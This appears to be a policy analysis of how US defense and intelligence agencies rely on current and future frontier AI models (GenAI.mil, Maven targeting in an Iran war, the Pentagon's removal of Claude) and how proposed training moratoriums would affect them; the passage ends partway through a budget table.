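# Military and intelligence dependence on next-generation AI models under a training moratorium

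## What would a training moratorium stop, and what would it leave running?

A training moratorium is a ban or pause on training more capable frontier AI models that leaves existing models in use. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, most of them American or Chinese, release stronger ones every few months. People who want a moratorium mostly fear that these advances will lead to artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans at practically every mental task and that nobody may be able to control. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have a different interest in these advances, because they use current models, plan around future ones, and watch rivals do both. Whether they could accept a moratorium depends first on what it would stop, and proposals differ on this more than their titles suggest.

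### One model, before and after a halt

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a language model in its data center, and an intelligence agency installs a copy on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. An analyst gives the model two hundred intercepted messages in a foreign language and asks which mention a certain shipment.

The copy on that network is a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters. Training sets those numbers. The company's computers feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. This takes compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. Policy writers measure the compute that goes into a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic.

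Inference is running the finished model. When the analyst submits her question, the agency's chips use the model's parameters to compute an answer, and the parameters don't change. The agency can do this without anything more from the company. If all training stopped tonight, she would get answers of the same quality tomorrow, as long as somebody kept the chips running.

Post-training falls between the two. It means training an existing model further, usually at lower cost. The agency might fine-tune its copy on ten years of its own reports so that the model learns house abbreviations and formats. That changes the model's parameters, so a treaty could well count it as training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters,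 including fine-tuning. The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for a halt.

Techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as rewriting its instructions, are not training under that definition. An agency could also connect the model to new databases or let it compute for longer before it answers. So a frozen model, one that stays in service with no stronger successor allowed, can still become more useful. Scher and colleagues treat this as a weakness in their own plan. They see the gains developers have found from longer computation at inference as an early sign that limits on training may not stop capabilities from improving.

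### Alone, on trust, or under inspection

How a moratorium affects an agency depends on who else observes it. If one country pauses alone, its models stop improving while everyone else's continue to improve. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Both figures are rough estimates of the time until another developer matches the most advanced models that existed when the pause began, after which any country that paused would start to fall behind.

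Rivals could instead pause on trust, each stopping because the other says it has, without inspections. The best-known appeal for a pause, an open letter of 2023, came close to this. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, according to the text reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but no body existed that could have verified it, and the labs went on training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have since said they would slow down if others did, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. That condition would be hard to meet. Scher and colleagues expect Beijing and Washington each to assume that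 the other is hiding chips.

That suspicion is the reason for the third kind of pause, in which rivals stop under verification. Each side uses inspections, records and intelligence to check that the other is complying and to expose a breakout, in which one side secretly resumes training while the other still complies. MIRI's draft and the AI Futures Project's plan both propose this kind of pause. The Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress would begin as a pause by one country. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would oblige a new federal department to seek international agreements, and that Representative Greg Casar acknowledged objections to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

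### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is the strictest and most precise of the three proposals. It sets separate limits for pre-training (the first large run that creates a model) and post-training. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, however large the run.

| Compute used in the run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training, including all further training of older models |
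|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs prior approval and monitoring | Needs prior approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs prior approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing about $500,000 in total in 2025, would reach the lowest threshold in about a week and the highest in two years. Developers had already passed the highest threshold when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the permitted amount, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The draft would not withdraw any of them. Many are free to download, and Scher and colleagues think it is hopeless to stop people from running them but feasible to prevent heavy modification.

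Light alteration of existing models stays legal, and the agency in the example would probably notice no difference. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of agency reports would then take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a seventeenth of the reporting threshold. Reaching the ban would take some 170 billion tokens. This leaves ample room for an agency to train its model on its own files, but much less for a contractor who hopes to turn an old model into a substantially stronger one.

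A cap on compute alone would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification, and it limits monitored training runs to a list of approved techniques. It allows narrow applications, which may even get permission for runs above the top limit. Its examples include self-driving cars and medical technology but no military uses.

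The halt could last for decades. Existing models would keep running throughout, but operators would have to power down any AI chips whose use inspectors could not adequately verify. This requirement would immediately matter to a secretive agency.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI progress slows for most of the decade between those dates. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, describes its aim in *Introducing Plan A* as a golden mean in the speed of AI progress.

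*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short online summary, describes a plan in which AI scales up rapidly in the early 2030s and development pauses in the mid-2030s, once models have reached the level of a human genius. Researchers would use the pause to work on making such systems safe, and companies would then deploy them by the million. Under this plan, unlike MIRI's, a defense ministry would receive years of better models before the pause, and the frozen model would be far stronger than anything in service now.

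The deal forbids from the start a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the AI research and each generation speeds up the next. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this ban as one of the plan's four principles. The others are open publication of what happens in frontier training centers, broad access to comparable capability across companies and countries, and reversibility. Data centers that serve customers would stay private, so ordinary inference would continue out of view. Reversibility, however, means that if the deal collapsed, the chips added under it would be destroyed, possibly by kill switches the rival controls, and any models an agency was running on those chips would stop running.

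The project's announcement gives neither a compute ceiling nor a rule on fine-tuning. The plan allows supervised frontier training for years, so it would be odd for it to stop an agency from adapting an older model in that time. Whether an agency could do so during the pause itself is unclear. A critical essay, also titled *AI 2040*, argues more broadly that the plan explains in great detail how to make compute use visible to both governments but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. The scenario also sketches a harsher "Plan S", which one commenter on the announcement interprets as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. One of the authors told another commenter that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

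### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in that Congress. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced" systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that these are systems trained on 10²⁵ operations or more. That threshold is ten times MIRI's upper limit and well above the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. The pause would start immediately and has no set end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to file plans before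 developing a system and get approval before deploying it.

So far this resembles a training moratorium, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but another provision reaches models already in use. Del Schlangen quotes it in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics of superintelligence and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' press release stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which is also on the list. If a court accepted that description, possessing a current frontier model would be an offense. The sponsors may intend something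 milder. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that existing models would be modified rather than confiscated. However, Schlangen's reading is closer to the bill's operative words, and an agency's lawyers would have to start from those.

The pause described in the summary covers "advanced AI development", and the summary does not mention fine-tuning. The pause would presumably not apply to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, whether fine-tuning is allowed would depend largely on whether adapting a finished model counts as developing it.

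Schlangen's argument raises a problem that is not limited to this bill. A moratorium that stops training but allows inference makes sense as long as running a model is harmless. Scher and colleagues concede that governments would have to control inference too if developers had already trained a model that could cause catastrophe simply by running, or one that could substantially automate AI development. Writing in 2025, they treated this as a situation to prevent. Reason reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. The case for leaving every existing model unrestricted weakens the longer a moratorium is delayed.

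### Two kinds of dependence

Suppose governments adopt a moratorium that stops training but spares models already in use. An analyst who uses one of those models to work with intercepted messages has what can be called service dependence, meaning that losing the model would disrupt her work. The moratorium doesn't affect her, because she can keep using it. But a program office in the same agency has ordered software to plan supply convoys without a person checking each step. Today's models make too many mistakes for that, and the office signed the contract because it expected models to make fewer within two years. This is upgrade dependence, or reliance on better models arriving later, and a freeze on training disrupts the office's plan even though existing models keep running.

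A commander can test how much a unit depends on a service by turning it off for a day. Dependence on future upgrades is harder to see because it lies in budgets, delivery schedules and assumptions about what an adversary will have by the time the upgrades arrive. Fine-tuning may narrow the gap for the convoy planners, but they can't count on it to close the gap. How much the gap matters also depends on the kind of pause. A verified mutual halt also keeps the rival's convoy software from getting a newer model, whereas if only one country stops, the other may already be training the kind of model its planners are waiting for.

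## How much do defense and intelligence agencies depend on the models they have?

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its staff to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from all its systems. The US was a week into a war with Iran, and commanders were using Claude to help choose targets. The order came close to being a switch-off test. What followed is better evidence of dependence than the user counts that officials quote at conferences, which show how many people have opened a tool but not what they would do without it. The counts still show where the models are and what work people give them.

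### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models for office work. It opened in December 2025, and the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have all since chosen it as their preferred AI system. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). Mazol said that when the second Trump administration took office, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, and they had only models built by military laboratories.

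Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, put the number of users at 1.5 million in June, which fits Mazol's figure. But in the same week that Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users than Mazol said had ever used the site. Officials were presumably counting different things. Mazol's other number is a better measure of dependence. About half a million people, one in six, seem to use generative AI for their jobs nearly every day.

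Staff use the site for paperwork much of the time. Officials have boasted of drafting reports to Congress with it, according to Hale. By April 2026 staff had also used it to build 100,000 agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. Some of the use is compulsory. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who won't look at work that the team hasn't run through AI at least once, partly to make people learn the skill. Compulsory use raises the usage count without showing that anyone needs the tool.

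If GenAI.mil went down for a day, half a million people would work more slowly, but most of them could presumably write their reports as they did in 2025. Losing a single model would matter even less. The site began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. Adding ChatGPT took months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, but now that the site has three suppliers, an office worker who loses one model can open another.

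It is also unclear how much this kind of work depends on stronger models. Another official told Vincent that a job that takes 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer takes four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed poor integration, since GenAI.mil couldn't connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. Engineers could fix that during a freeze. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, worries less about the quality of the models than about having enough computing capacity to run them. He wants the department to choose models of the right size for each job so that inference costs less, Harper reported. For much office work, that would mean using a smaller model than the best available.

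### Eight companies on the classified networks

The Pentagon keeps classified work on separate networks. Mazol said the department would extend frontier models from its unclassified network to SIPR, which carries secret material, then to JWICS, which carries top-secret material, and into Special Access Programs, which require permission beyond a security clearance. An analyst at those levels can't open a commercial website when the approved model fails, so the number of approved suppliers matters more there than it does for unclassified office work.

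For a long time the Pentagon effectively had one frontier AI model, Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on May 1, 2026 the department increased the number of frontier AI vendors allowed to work on its highest-classification networks from one to eight. The administration presents this as a historic step that puts advanced AI directly in the hands of warfighters.

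An agreement lets a company deploy its products on a network, but that doesn't mean anyone there uses them or that the department knows how they fail. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon has not added testing facilities, staff or legal capacity to match the longer list of suppliers. Since the announcement, the Pentagon's protection against losing one of its eight suppliers has therefore grown only to the extent that it has tested and installed their models.

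Intelligence agencies disclose much less than the armed forces, and no figures as detailed as Mazol's are public for the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's plans for its top-secret network apply there too, as does, on paper, its ban on Claude. The CIA is independent of the Pentagon, but a memorandum on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 covers the whole "national security enterprise". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* promises the most advanced systems to "intelligence professionals" as well as to soldiers. The government therefore wants intelligence officers to use frontier models, but how much work would stop without them is secret.

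Trump's memorandum directs agencies to prevent anyone, including suppliers, from switching off, weakening or altering without prior approval any AI system that American troops rely on. This clause suggests that the administration thinks the military could not easily absorb the loss of a model. The clause concerns dependence on the continued service of existing models, so a moratorium that leaves those models running would not violate it. But the same memorandum also calls for the rapid onboarding of the newest models from several vendors, and a moratorium would end that.

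### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is the clearest case of military reliance on AI. Palantir, a software company, built it to combine intelligence and data from many separate systems for commanders and to speed up targeting. Claude summarized this material and helped propose and rank targets until the Pentagon removed it from the system. According to Scientific American, Claude could not fire weapons itself.

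Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol, who attributed the growth to the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). People now use it away from the battlefield too, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its functions. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, meaning a lasting acquisition program, by the end of the fiscal year.

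Stanley says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. This probably increases dependence more than the number of users does, because a headquarters can no longer fall back on a system the military has retired. However, most of this dependence is on Maven as a whole, including its data connections and maps, and much less is on any particular language model inside it.

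The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 38 days the US military struck 13,000 targets, an average of about 340 a day. Citing a book on Project Maven, Kane and Chaudhry also write that the program has since raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

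Commanders clearly valued the system, but the figures don't show how much the language model contributed. Sensors, communications and weapons also changed between 2003 and 2026, and Maven does much more than run Claude. Nobody has published a comparison of the same staff choosing targets with and without the model. The number of targets also measures effort more than success. Stanley told the conference that the military is very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains for a war of 90 or 180 days, and that the department has underestimated how long wars last.

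The limits were most visible at Minab, where a strike killed about 120 children at a school. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

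The causes of the strike are still disputed, so it can't count as a proven failure of the model. Even if the officials in those reports are right about all three causes, the military could act on each one with the models it already has, and a moratorium wouldn't prevent that. Correcting old intelligence means updating a database, and heeding warnings is a matter of procedure. Over-reliance could even get worse with a better model, because people check a tool less often when it is usually right. A stronger model might, however, have noticed that a building's record conflicted with newer images of it.

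Other faults do call for better models. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 test called HalluLens, on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, and in the worst case to 94 percent of questions about things that don't exist. Developers have long since replaced the models it tested. Invented facts are dangerous for a targeting cell because a model presents them as fluently as true ones, with precise coordinates. Kane and Chaudhry warn of automation bias, people's well-documented tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation. They also expect operators in the field who have learned to distrust a model to bypass it. Better testing and operator training would help with both problems but wouldn't make a frozen model more accurate.

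### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

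In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an administration official objected that the limits of the two prohibitions were unclear, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block an application. This, too, is an argument from service dependence, since a refusal in the middle of an operation would be serious only if the operation relied on the model. The same official conceded that there would have to be an "orderly replacement" if the Pentagon cut Anthropic off.

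Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", which let him exclude it from the Pentagon's systems under a 2018 procurement law. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Trump had meanwhile ordered all federal agencies to stop using them.

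The military still kept using Claude in Iran. *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (McNamee) reports that, according to sources who spoke to the Washington Post, it would continue until a replacement was ready. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Stanley said on March 17 it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use there. The 38 days of strikes, counted from February 28, ended in early April. So if Stanley's forecast was right, the main command in the war relied throughout the campaign on a model that the Pentagon had declared a security risk. The Marine Corps, by contrast, had ruled out Claude for its part of Maven by March 20, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton).

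Replacing Claude would be slow, according to Scientific American. Technicians have to remove each connection between Claude and other software separately, and any replacement must pass strict security reviews before anyone can use it on a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months", one expert told the magazine. Operators also have habits to unlearn, because every model makes characteristic mistakes. People who have worked with Claude for months know where to double-check it, and they would have to learn this again with a new model.

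On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. He told reporters that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The department had already missed its own 180-day deadline, which passed on September 2. No official appears to have announced since September 10 that the move is complete.

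Michael called the change "great". He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending a policy he had helped carry out, and he offered no test results. The official who paid for Claude at home evidently disagreed, although that person was comparing a full commercial product with the restricted tools on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon has published nothing showing whether targeting or analysis got better or worse after the switch.

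The courts have so far left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out. Anthropic brought two cases because the government had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin blocked the wider campaign, including the order to all federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, but preserved the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude. Unless a higher court reverses her, the CIA and other agencies outside the Pentagon may lawfully buy Claude.

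In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). As of November 20, Morse thought a rehearing likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A victory for Anthropic would lift the label, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy its models.

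### A new supplier and newer models at the same time

The removal of Claude was a natural experiment on service dependence, and it showed that the Pentagon's dependence was serious but temporary. The Pentagon lost access to the model for reasons unrelated to how well it worked, so the time it took to recover is a rough measure of how much it had relied on Claude. In March, commanders in the Iran campaign still needed Claude for the next several weeks. Replacing it across the classified systems took about half a year, under heavy political pressure and during a war.

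It was temporary because other companies had comparable models to sell. This wasn't obvious at the time of the break. xAI had just signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, but sources told Axios that it was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). Gemini and ChatGPT were then available only on unclassified systems. Seven months later, Michael reported that users preferred the replacements. The sources may have underrated Claude's competitors, but developers also released stronger models in the meantime, and Michael credited "newer versions" of ChatGPT.

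This makes the experiment hard to apply to a moratorium. The Pentagon changed its supplier and upgraded its models at the same time, so the users' verdict may reflect the quality of OpenAI's work or just the extra months of progress. If all training had stopped in February, the Pentagon would have had to pick a replacement from the models that existed then. It could probably have managed, since ChatGPT and Gemini were already strong, but some units might have had to accept a worse tool than the one they gave up. The episode is therefore good evidence that an agency can do without a particular company, but weak evidence that it can do without further progress.

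Michael's own account of the lesson suggests upgrade dependence. He said American troops would have been in a worse position if the Pentagon's only model had been one "that hadn't kept up with the frontier", and that the department needs several companies because the leading one changes every month or even every week. In this example, the model still runs as it did when purchased, and the harm comes entirely from better models existing elsewhere. Having many suppliers solves that problem as long as at least one of them keeps improving, so it gives no protection against a moratorium that would stop all eight companies at once.

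However, Michael was worried about falling behind others, so his concern would apply fully to a pause by American companies alone but hardly at all to one that every developer observed. Stanley also objected to slowing down alone when he responded in September to calls for a slowdown in AI development. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", he said, according to Graham's report. The department is not planning for either kind of pause. In November it renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

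## Which military plans and purchases assume better models?

On January 9, 2026, before the war with Iran and the break with Anthropic, Hegseth signed a six-page strategy to turn the Pentagon into an "AI-first" force. In it, he called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", fueled by the accelerating progress of private companies (Department of War, 2026). Anyone who plans on that basis expects better models, but whether the plans would fail without them depends on what each order, project and budget line is supposed to deliver.

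### The 30-day rule

Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which Stanley runs, to agree with suppliers on a delivery schedule that would let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He added that this "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

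An official comparing two AI companies should therefore give a lot of weight to how quickly each can deliver updates. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that the choice of suppliers may come to depend partly on how often they update. But a primary criterion is weaker than a condition that every bidder must meet, and Hegseth gave the same rank to benchmarks of a model's "objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning. He set no penalty for a supplier that takes 60 days, and no minimum level of ability for the models.

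The rule sets no minimum capability and measures only the delay between a company's release of a model and the military's use of it, so a moratorium would make it easy to obey. If no company released anything new, the Pentagon would soon have the latest model installed and could then comply indefinitely. It could also comply if only American companies stopped while Chinese models kept improving, which is plainly not what Hegseth wanted. The rule is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon expects better models and wants them without delay, but weak evidence that any particular military task depends on them.

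Hegseth also ordered program managers to buy systems whose parts they can exchange "at commercial velocity to maintain overmatch", or clear military superiority. He did not specify a number of days. In practice, a contractor has to document the connections between parts well enough for another company to plug in a new one without the contractor's help. A language model is one such part. If a logistics program sends questions to a model through a documented connection and receives answers in a fixed format, technicians can replace the model without changing the maps and databases around it. The slow removal of Claude showed that the Pentagon was far from being able to do this in 2026.

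Exchangeable parts would still be useful under a freeze, because an agency could switch between existing models or install a version it had fine-tuned on its own files. In *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, a Forecast International analysis, Vincent Carchidi treats this part of the strategy as a fairly harmless continuation of older policy and finds the 30-day rule much more striking.

### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

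The strategy also set up seven Pace-Setting Projects, each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. None of the public descriptions specifies the model performance a project needs, so the verdicts in this table are judgments about what each project would have to produce.

| Project | Official aim | Could it be finished with frozen models? |
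|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Give leading American models to three million personnel at all classification levels | Yes |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for building and deploying agents in office work | Yes |
| Swarm Forge | Have combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Yes |
| Agent Network | Use agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | Decision support, yes; the full aim probably needs better models |
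| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Probably needs better models |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-based simulation to stay ahead of adversaries who use AI | The documents don't say |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | The documents don't say |

GenAI.mil has to provide access to AI models, and existing models are enough for that. They can also still speed up plenty of work. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, Michael (2026) told Congress that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the site to write an operations order, which sets out what every unit in a corps must do. Such an order runs to more than 2,000 pages and used to take six to nine months. Using GenAI.mil, nine writers finished one in six weeks. The order was for an exercise, and Michael didn't assess its quality, but the corps used models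 from spring 2026 or earlier, which would remain available under a freeze.

Enterprise Agents has to produce a playbook of instructions. Its writers can draw on the many agents that staff have already built on GenAI.mil, and the playbook would stay current longer if the models stopped changing.

Swarm Forge is a series of contests. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks in January 2026, and the CDAO chose 25 companies for a second trial scheduled for June. The contests can continue with whatever software the companies have. Small drones can't run frontier models onboard. They use smaller, specialized programs, which a moratorium on frontier training might well not restrict.

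It is harder to tell whether Agent Network assumes better models, because officials have described it in two ways. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes the version launched in June. That version builds on Palantir's command software, which underlies Maven, and on a smaller company's agent-coordination program, which was already running on government systems. The agents scan intelligence and operational data and offer commanders options within seconds, but they don't choose or strike targets. Frozen models could do that job about as well as they do now. The January strategy went further and included carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. A commander who lets agents take more of those steps with fewer checks needs models that invent fewer facts than today's.

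Open Arsenal has the most demanding target, because getting from years to hours would require software to do nearly all of the analysis and design without waiting for people. Yet much of the work on the project so far has little to do with better models. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Open Arsenal and Project Grant break down barriers between military and intelligence data, which fall under different parts of US law. The CDAO also held a hackathon in San Diego in June to build working software for Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. Whether the target is achievable also depends on what counts as a weapon. Current models might make it possible to produce new settings for a radar jammer in hours, but no language model will cut the time to manufacture a new missile to hours.

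Stanley described Ender's Foundry as a simulation environment for developing tactics and improving how people and machines work together. Existing models can take part in simulations, but the project also aims to stay ahead of adversaries, so the models it needs depend on how much adversaries improve. If adversaries' models were frozen too, existing models might be enough. Project Grant is too vague to judge, since no public document explains what "dynamic pressure" is or how to tell whether the project has succeeded.

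Carchidi points out that several of the strategy's directives are very general and that nothing in it requires the projects to use large language models. Hegseth's own account of an AI-first force also relies on existing technology. He asked staff to imagine how they would have designed their procedures "if current AI technology existed when they were created", and then to rebuild them that way. A department of three million people could spend many years on that work without any new models.

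### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, requires agencies to give their staff frontier AI models "without delay". It gave them 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing accordingly. Its stated aim is "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce.

This goal, like the 30-day rule, is set relative to what ordinary customers have. A moratorium would stop the gap between them and the government from growing, and agencies could then close it at their own pace. Trump's larger goal is an enduring AI advantage over every adversary, so a pause by American companies alone would work directly against it.

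NSPM-11 requires agencies to check that AI systems are secure and work as intended. The Pentagon and the intelligence chiefs had the same 120 days to submit standard test methods. A separate plan for computing facilities was to include a national security test range, if Congress paid for it. No agency appears to have announced that it met these deadlines.

The memorandum forbids suppliers to interfere with systems in use and requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, and may build their own AI where commercial products are unsuitable. The ban on unapproved changes would incidentally help under a moratorium, because it gives an agency that trusts an older model grounds to refuse its replacement.

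Readers have disagreed about which of these orders matters most. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees nearly the opposite, because the memorandum insists on testing and warns against overreliance on contractors. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes a middle position in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, arguing that the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The memorandum's text fits his reading best, since it sets the same deadline for faster purchasing and for test methods. But it has no rule for what to do when a new model is available before testers have finished, which will happen with almost every release.

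### What the money would buy

The clearest budget figures, all of them requests, come from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). "Mandatory" here means money the Pentagon hoped to get through a special budget bill, on top of its ordinary annual funding.

| Budget line | Request | What the Pentagon would still have if no new model came |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defenses against drones, logistics and control software |
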